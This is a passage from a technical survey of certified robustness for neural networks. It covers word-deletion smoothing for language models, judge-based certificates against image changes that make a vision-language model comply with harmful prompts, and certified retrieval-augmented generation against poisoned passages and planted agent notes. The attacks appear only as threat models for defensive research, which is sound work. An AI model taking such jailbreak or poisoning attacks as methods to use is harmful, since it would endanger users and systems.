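The same bound covers any mixture of k insertions, deletions and replacements, because an inserted word, for example, has no effect if the noise removes it. Masking, used in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), instead puts a blank marker in place of each removed word. This preserves the length of the text, but the certificates cover only replacements, so they do not apply if an attacker inserts even one word.

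The drawback of deletion is that at p = 0.9 the model receives only a tenth of the prompt on average. If a question depends on three particular words, all three survive in about one copy out of a thousand.

### Why classifiers can afford it

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, trained the language model RoBERTa to classify texts after random deletion. These are their results at the best of three deletion rates for each dataset:

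| Texts | Average words | Deleted | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, smoothed | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

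About 23 random words are enough to recognise most spam. Accuracy drops most on film reviews, perhaps because a single "not" can reverse the opinion.

An attack of k edits can lower the top label's probability by up to 1 − p^k and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the label is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − p^k). Even a classifier that gives every noisy copy the same label can therefore be certified for at most 3 edits at a deletion rate of p = 0.8, 6 at 0.9 and 13 at 0.95. The median email and the median LUN article are certified up to the limit for their deletion rate.

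Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on length. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts words now changes that rate too. The paper reports that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In *CERT-ED*'s results, each extra edit multiplies that number by a few million, so 30 orders of magnitude would mean only four or five more edits.

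*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certifies labels produced by large language models. It first cuts the input down to its most informative words, then masks some of these and fills the gaps with synonyms. Its bound multiplies the usual masking bound by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how reliably the synonyms preserve the meaning. But a model could in principle change its label whenever the input contains an altered word, so a γ below 1 requires an assumption about the model. The certificate applies to the shortened input, whereas an attacker who edits the full prompt might change which words are kept.

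### Why generation is harder

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all earlier ones, so one changed token can alter the rest of the answer. Bounds on single steps therefore add up quickly. If an attack can shift every next-token distribution by 0.01, the distributions over 100-token answers can be up to 0.63 apart.

Deletion smoothing avoids this accumulation if the system draws the noise once and writes the whole answer from the same shortened prompt. The bound 1 − p^k then applies to complete answers of any length. This guarantee works for any language model, but it is weak. If the smoothed model gives dangerous instructions 1% of the time, an attacker who changes five words of the prompt might raise that to 42%, and one who adds 20 words might raise it to 89%. A tenth of a question is also rarely enough to determine the answer, although a tenth of an email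 is enough to recognize spam.

Choosing what to certify is also difficult, because texts separated by a small edit distance can have opposite meanings, as with "normal" and "abnormal", while two paraphrases of the same advice may share hardly any words. The March 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* concludes that existing certificates fit components such as image encoders best, and that certifying the whole process of generating an answer remains challenging.

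### Returning the most central answer

Center smoothing needs only a distance between outputs, so it could return the sampled answer closest to the others in edit distance. If the noise deletes each word with probability p and an attacker replaces k words, the ball around that answer must contain more than 1/2 + (1 − p^k) of the answers to the clean prompt. At p = 0.9, this threshold is 60% for one replaced word and 91% for five, and it cannot be met for seven or more. Suppose slightly more than 91% of the answers differ from the returned one by at most two words. By the 3R guarantee, replacing five words of the prompt then changes the returned answer by at most six words, before any margin for sampling error. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published such a certificate for a language model's answers.

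Speech recognition is easier because the input is sound, so Gaussian noise works as usual. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models. They therefore used ROVER, an older algorithm that aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. At their stronger noise level, the recogniser DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 63% from a single run, 69% with a majority vote over 100 whole transcripts and 50% with ROVER over 16. Training on noisy speech as well reduced it to 12%, close to the original model's 9.7% without noise.

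This word-by-word vote has no certificate, but Olivier and Raj prove a bound for single noisy runs by counting acceptable outputs, as *RS-Reg* does for numbers. A transcript is acceptable if its word error rate relative to a chosen transcript is below some threshold. They did not compute certificates because they expected to need tens of thousands of runs per recording. A certificate with a smaller radius would need far fewer runs. If all of 100 runs gave acceptable transcripts, the radius would be 1.5σ at 99.9% confidence.

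They leave open whether center smoothing would give a tighter bound. If center smoothing used the same chosen transcript as its center, its bound would be looser, up to three times the threshold, but it would apply to the transcript the system returns rather than to a typical noisy run. Recent work on audio, such as *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), still certifies labels.

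### Grouping answers with a judge

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat generation as classification. They add Gaussian noise to the image given to a vision-language model, leave the written prompt unchanged, and have a second model, the judge, sort the answers into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", or a robot's possible actions, such as opening its gripper. For open questions, the judge groups answers that mean the same thing, and the system returns an answer from the largest group. The usual classifier certificate can then be calculated from the largest class's share of the answers.

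The open-question version counts the same answers it used to form its groups, so a strict certificate would need a fresh batch of answers for the count.

Judges make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues relate the share the judge reports, q, to the true share, t. If the judge is wrong at the same rate e in both directions, then

q = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e, so t = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, t is 0.94. Whenever q is above one half and e is below one half, q underestimates t, so the certificate is valid even if e is unknown.

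Without the assumption of equal errors, the system could certify "harmless" although most of its answers are harmful. For example, if only 40% of the answers are harmless, a judge that misses 20% of harmful answers and never flags a harmless one would label 52% of the answers harmless.

Running a large model thousands of times is expensive, so Seferis and colleagues also estimate how the average radius depends on the number of noisy copies n. Compared with unlimited copies, it shrinks to a fraction of about

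1 − 1.64·z/√n,

where z is 3.29 at 99.9% confidence. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The formula assumes that the top class has a share of at least 0.7 on nearly all inputs.

They tested it on LLaVA 1.6 with 40 harmful prompts, using Gemma 2 as the judge. They want to rule out changes to the accompanying image that make the model comply instead of refusing. With σ = 0.5, 100 copies gave about half the radius of 10,000 and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy. Halving the radius is a substantial loss, though they describe the loss as minimal. Some prompts got no certificate because the model mostly complied once the image was noisy. On four graphics cards, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds, while up to about 50 took hardly longer than a single answer.

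This guarantee does not cover an attacker who can edit the prompt, and Seferis and colleagues call the design of suitable "noisy prompts" an open problem. Deletion noise would work in principle, since the share of "harmless" verdicts could fall by at most 1 − p^k. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach. It adds noise by randomly masking or replacing words, and the safety of a text is one of the properties it seeks to certify. No certificate specifically for image captions appears to have been published by December 2026, although grouping by meaning would also apply to captions.

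### Answers built from retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. An attacker may get a web page into the search results, and can write anything on that page. The input radius is therefore measured in corrupted passages rather than edited words.

RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), runs the model on each passage separately, so one bad passage can corrupt only one answer. It adds no noise, and its guarantee is deterministic. It combines the answers by majority vote for multiple-choice questions and has two methods of combining them for free text.

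**By keyword.** The system extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from these keywords alone. Suppose one of ten passages is corrupted, and a keyword must occur in at least two answers to be kept. For the question "What is the highest mountain?", "Everest" occurs in eight clean answers, "Nepal" in one and "Fuji" in none. The attacker cannot remove "Everest" or add "Fuji", but can decide whether "Nepal" is kept. The certification procedure runs the model on both possible keyword lists and reports the worse score.

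The system generates text token by token, adding up the next-token probabilities from all the passages at each step. One corrupted passage can change each token's total by at most 1. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the system uses the token that the model would write without any passages, which the attacker cannot influence. With a required lead of 4 and one corrupted passage, a lead above 5 among the clean passages always gives the leading token, and a lead of 3 or less always gives the passage-free one. If the lead is above 3 but no more than 5, the attacker can choose between the two. Because one changed token can alter all the later ones, the procedure follows both branches and produces a finite list of possible texts.

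These are the results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified for one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Majority vote | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| RealtimeQA (short answers) | Keyword | 61 | 64 | 34 |
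| RealtimeQA (short answers) | Token by token | 61 | 61 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (short answers) | Keyword | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Natural Questions (short answers) | Token by token | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies | Keyword | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
| Biographies | Token by token | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Certified accuracy drops far more for free text than for multiple choice. For some settings, Xiang and colleagues scored only a random sample of the possible biographies, so those figures are not strict bounds. When half of the passages are corrupted, the certified accuracy is zero. The method also does poorly on questions whose answer combines several passages, because the model never processes them together. With Mistral-7B, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

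*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) applies center smoothing to the passages themselves. The method forms all groups of a fixed size, represents each group as a vector, and picks the most central group. Ten passages give 45 pairs, and two poisoned passages can affect up to 17 of them. A ball that holds 40 pairs before the attack therefore still holds at least 23, a majority, afterwards, and the usual argument bounds how far the center moves. In tests with 20% of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded only 1% of the time and 71% of answers were correct. However, the certificate only limits how much the model's context changes, and a small change in context can still produce a different answer.

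*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every poisoned document if these are a minority and their internal representations in a separate language model lie far enough from those of clean documents. The second condition isn't guaranteed, because the attacker writes the poisoned documents. *SMSR* (2026) extends certificates based on random removal to AI agents that store notes between sessions, when an attacker may have planted a limited number of those notes.

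### The verdict and the text

A judge-based certificate covers only the judge's verdict, so an attack could change every word of an answer, or turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg, as long as the verdict remains "harmless". If the concern is that a model might explain how to rob a bank, this is acceptable, because the wording of its refusal is unimportant. For a summary of a medical record, the same certificate would be almost useless.

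The judge's verdict could also be wrong, and its error rate on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its error rate on answers that an attack produces. The smoothing bound partly addresses this problem because it also applies to the yes-or-no event "the answer is harmful and the judge calls it harmless". If this event occurs in at most 1% of noisy copies of the clean image, a perturbation of size σ can raise that to at most about 9%. To establish the 1% with 99% confidence, people would have to check about 460 answers and find no such errors.

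This objection applies less to RobustRAG, although it also used a language model to score the biographies. Unlike smoothing, its certification procedure lists every text that the system could produce under attack, so a better judge, or a person, can score those texts again.

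## Other perturbations, running cost and the limits of a guarantee

A developer can choose the output distance and the set of allowed perturbations separately. Center smoothing accepts nearly any output distance. Its proof uses the noise only to bound how far an event's probability can fall when the attacker changes the input, so any noise scheme with such a bound will work, including non-Gaussian ones.

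### Replacing the Gaussian noise

Research on smoothing usually either studies new kinds of noise for classifiers or finds new ways to combine outputs under Gaussian noise. Schuchardt and colleagues give a recipe for joining the two:

1. Choose a noise scheme that suits the attack.
2. Take an event with probability p on the clean input, and find the lowest and highest probability it could have on any permitted perturbed input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, solves this exactly. For the lowest value, it builds the event from the noisy copies that the attack makes rarer by the largest factor, until their total probability on the clean input is p.
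3. Put these two limits wherever a certificate contains Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ) or Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε1/σ).

The event is "the label is cat" for a majority vote, "the output is at most t" for the median, and "the output lies within R of the center" for center smoothing.

Laplace noise, for example, suits an attacker who is limited by the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. If the noise has scale b and the absolute changes add up to ε1, the attack makes no noisy copy more than e^(ε1/b) times as likely. A ball that misses a share 1 − p of the clean outputs therefore misses at most a share e^(ε1/b)(1 − p) after the attack. Center smoothing requires the missed share to stay below one half, so the ball must hold more than 1 − ½e^(−ε1/b) of the clean outputs, or about 82% when ε1 = b. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

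| Perturbation | What to randomize | What the bound depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to many values | Add Gaussian noise | Euclidean distance |
| Changes with a limited total | Add Laplace noise | Sum of absolute changes |
| Added or removed graph edges | Flip edges at random | Number of changed edges |
| Edited words | Delete words at random | Number of edits |
| A patch on the image | Hide all but a small part | Size of the patch |
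| Rotation or brightness | The angle or brightness itself | Size of the rotation or shift |

With medians, the certificate is a box of coordinate intervals, and the user must check that the whole box lies within ε2 of the clean output. Schuchardt and colleagues print this condition backwards, which would give a false proof that the output hardly changes.

### Patches

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object changes a few pixels completely. Turning a square of 5 by 5 pixels from black to white is a Euclidean change of 8.7, far more than smoothing with Gaussian noise can usually certify. Derandomized smoothing instead runs the network on one small part of the image at a time and hides the rest. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest combining the bounds from derandomized smoothing with center smoothing to certify image reconstruction against patches.

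Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and the network receives one vertical strip of 4 columns at a time, at each of 32 positions (strips that run off the right edge wrap around to the left). A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can change at most 8 of the 32 outputs. If the ball around the returned output holds 25 clean outputs, at least 17 remain in it after the attack, which is still a majority, so the usual argument limits the movement to 3R. The guarantee is deterministic because the procedure runs the network on every strip rather than on a random sample.

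The difficulty is getting a small R. A classifier can often recognise a cat from one strip, but a reconstruction network given an eighth of a picture has to fill in the rest, and its outputs for different strips will probably differ widely.

### Rotations and brightness

Brightening a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 0.1 is a Euclidean change of 39, although only one parameter, the brightness, changes. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) describes two ways to certify such transformations. One computes a region that contains every image the transformation can produce and passes it through the network, much as in interval bound propagation. The other applies smoothing to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels.

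Smoothing works for brightness because brightness shifts add up, as long as no pixel reaches the end of its range. If the noise shifts the brightness by a random amount with standard deviation 0.2 and the attacker shifts it by 0.1, the usual bound applies with ε1/σ = 0.5. Rotations don't add up exactly, because each one blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off corners, so a proof must also bound the resulting error. COMMIT handles this by simulating closely spaced angles and using pixel noise for the angles in between.

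If a transformation never changes a model's predictions, the model needs no extra noise, because its existing certificates already cover transformed inputs, as with the molecules earlier. Schuchardt and Günnemann apply this to shifts. For example, if moving a whole cloud of lidar points doesn't affect a classifier, its certificate only has to cover the movement left after subtracting the average shift. Moving 1,000 points one metre in the same direction is a Euclidean change of about 32 metres, but subtracting the average shift leaves no movement.

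### Edits that only remove words

The bound for random word deletion, 1 − p^k, covers any mixture of k edits, but an attacker who can only remove words is weaker. With probability p^k, the noise would have removed the same k words, so an event's probability on the clean text is at least p^k times its probability on the shortened text. The attacker can therefore multiply the probability by at most 1/p^k. For p = 0.9, removing five words can raise a 1% risk to at most 1.7%, whereas inserting or replacing five words might raise it to 42%.

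Some edits can also use more of the perturbation budget than others. Schuchardt and colleagues certified a graph network that classifies papers in the Citeseer citation graph, with a total budget of 25. When adding an attribute used 4 units of the budget instead of 1, certified accuracy rose from 6.6% to 23.4%. Increasing the units used by removing an attribute made no noticeable difference, which suggests that additions are the greater threat to this network.

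### What a certificate costs to run

| Method | Network runs per input | Networks it can handle | Certificates during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | About 100 to 1,000,000 | Any that can run often enough | If a wait of seconds or minutes is acceptable |
| Interval bounds | Equivalent of about 2 | Mostly small, specially trained ones | Yes, for those networks |
| Lipschitz networks | 1 | Specially built ones, up to about 2 billion parameters for classification | Yes, with every output |

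Smoothing requires many runs of the network for every new input. For center smoothing, Schuchardt and colleagues used 30,000 runs per molecular configuration, and 1,000 configurations took 10.5 hours on an older graphics card, or 38 seconds each. The same runs covered 1,000 different input radii, because changing the radius only changes which of the sorted distances is used. Cullen and colleagues point out that smoothing runs are independent, so more processors shorten the wait, and that each processor only needs enough memory for the network itself.

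Interval bounds take a single pass, but that pass needs much more memory, which limits network size. They can also be very loose. On the citation graph Cora-ML, Schuchardt and colleagues trained and certified a network in 1.2 minutes with interval bounds, but could certify at most 10 attribute changes. A tighter method based on linear bounds took 9.7 minutes and certified more than 50.

Lipschitz networks move most of the computation to training. The Lipschitz segmentation network described earlier takes about 0.1 seconds per street image, compared with a minute for SegCertify. However, Lipschitz networks are less accurate. Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 41% on ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, for the Lipschitz network LipNeXt, which has about 2 billion parameters. Smoothing a much smaller ResNet-50 gives 56% at the same radius, but requires running the network 2,000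 times per image.

Direct comparisons like this are rare. Cullen and colleagues note that the annual verification competition compares only methods related to interval bounds. They ask researchers to report memory use, running time and potential for parallel computing together.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues call their quick test from November 2026, described earlier, a proxy certificate. To set it up for a 5% error limit, they:

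1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images.
2. Add noise to each image once more and record the network's score for the predicted label.
3. Choose the lowest score threshold that rarely approves an image for which the full certificate failed. To keep errors below 5% under attack, they must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε1/σ) on clean images, or 1.6% at ε1/σ = 0.5.

For a new image, the system picks a label by majority vote and approves it if the label's score in one further noisy run is above the threshold. Guarding against a larger attack requires more calibration images, at least 62 at ε1/σ = 0.5 and 244 at ε1/σ = 1.

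Unlike an ordinary smoothing certificate, which covers one particular input, the proxy guarantees only that

probability(the attack changed the label and the test approves it) ≤ 5%,

averaged over clean inputs, calibration sets and noise. An unlucky calibration set can therefore exceed the limit. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so at the 56% approval rate on ImageNet, up to 9% of the approvals could be wrong.

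The certificate fails more often on some kinds of input. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the full certificate failed for 6% of all approved images but for 12% of approved images of cats and deer. The risk of failure was 10–11% for images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88, and 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth. An attacker who can choose which clean images to start from could pick those with a higher risk, and the guarantee does not cover this case.

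Running the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image recovers the lost approvals. This took an average of 829 runs at a radius of 0.14 and 1,512 at 0.5, instead of 2,000. The guarantee still holds only on average, because the quick test alone decides the images it accepts.

The proof has a gap. It treats the test as a fixed function of the noisy image, but the printed algorithm uses the score of the predicted label, and the attack changes that label. Calibrating with the highest score of any label would close the gap.

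The text results have a more serious problem. Zargarbashi and colleagues state them for inserted words but use the formula 1/p^k, which is for removed words. An inserted word survives the noise with probability 1 − p and can then trigger an approval that never occurred on the clean text, so the formula cannot hold for insertions. Their figures, such as 45% of news texts approved for two edits compared with 78% for the full certificate, should therefore apply to attackers who remove words.

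All these experiments used classifiers. The proof needs only a certificate that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "the box cannot move by more than 0.2", so a proxy for center smoothing seems possible. It would save less, though, because computing the smoothed output took 20,000 of the 30,000 runs in the molecular experiments, and a proxy would replace only the other 10,000.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

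Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They write mainly about classifiers, but their objections apply to other outputs too.

A certificate guarantees only that an output is stable, so the output can still be wrong, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that the image is clean. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information. Center smoothing rarely abstains, so the equivalent warning sign is a large ε2.

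The attack model that Zargarbashi and colleagues use suggests a partial reply. Distance between images is symmetric, so if the received image is within ε1 of the clean one, a certificate computed for the received image also covers the clean image. The output is then within ε2 of the clean image's output, and the user doesn't need to know whether an attack took place. For one-sided edits the direction reverses, so defending against inserted words means certifying the received text against removals. This reply fails if the attacker exceeds ε1, and it doesn't show that the clean output was right, though tests on labelled data can estimate how often it is.

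Certified radii are also often smaller than changes people cannot see, and a radius measured in one distance may guarantee little in another. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 covers changing every value at once by at most 0.0013, a third of an 8-bit step.

Stronger noise can extend the certified radius but reduces accuracy on small perturbations. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. The certificate holds within the smaller of two radii, one within which the chosen noise level cannot change and one within which the label cannot change at that noise level. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

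The same idea would work for center smoothing, since the noise stays constant throughout the certified region. But covering larger attacks with center smoothing usually requires a larger ε2, and the guarantee may become vacuous before ε1 reaches a realistic size.

Certificates can also help attackers, because knowing the radius lets them skip the inputs inside it, which can speed up their search. Certificates for structured outputs can reveal more. For example, a segmentation map with abstentions marks the only pixels whose majority class an attack within the radius could change. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who has the network can compute the certificate anyway, so hiding it helps only against attackers who don't. Knowing the certificate also doesn't make any attack inside the radius possible.

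The guarantee must also apply to the system people use. If a developer certifies a smoothed detector but installs the base model because it is faster, the certificate no longer applies. Lipschitz networks avoid this mismatch, but their code can still contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.4% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, yet attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that figure allows.

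The power method, a common way to compute a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below. If it stops at 0.8 when the true constant is 1, every certified radius is 25% too large. Gram iteration approaches the constant from above, so stopping it early gives radii that are smaller than necessary but still valid.

Cullen and colleagues agree with the objection that partial protection is better than none, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences. They answer the objection that certificates are currently meant for specialists by saying that other people will come to rely on them too. Both answers concern how people interpret a certificate, and neither casts doubt on the theorems. They suggest that certification software follow the example of OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy whose contributors check both the code and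 the proofs behind it.
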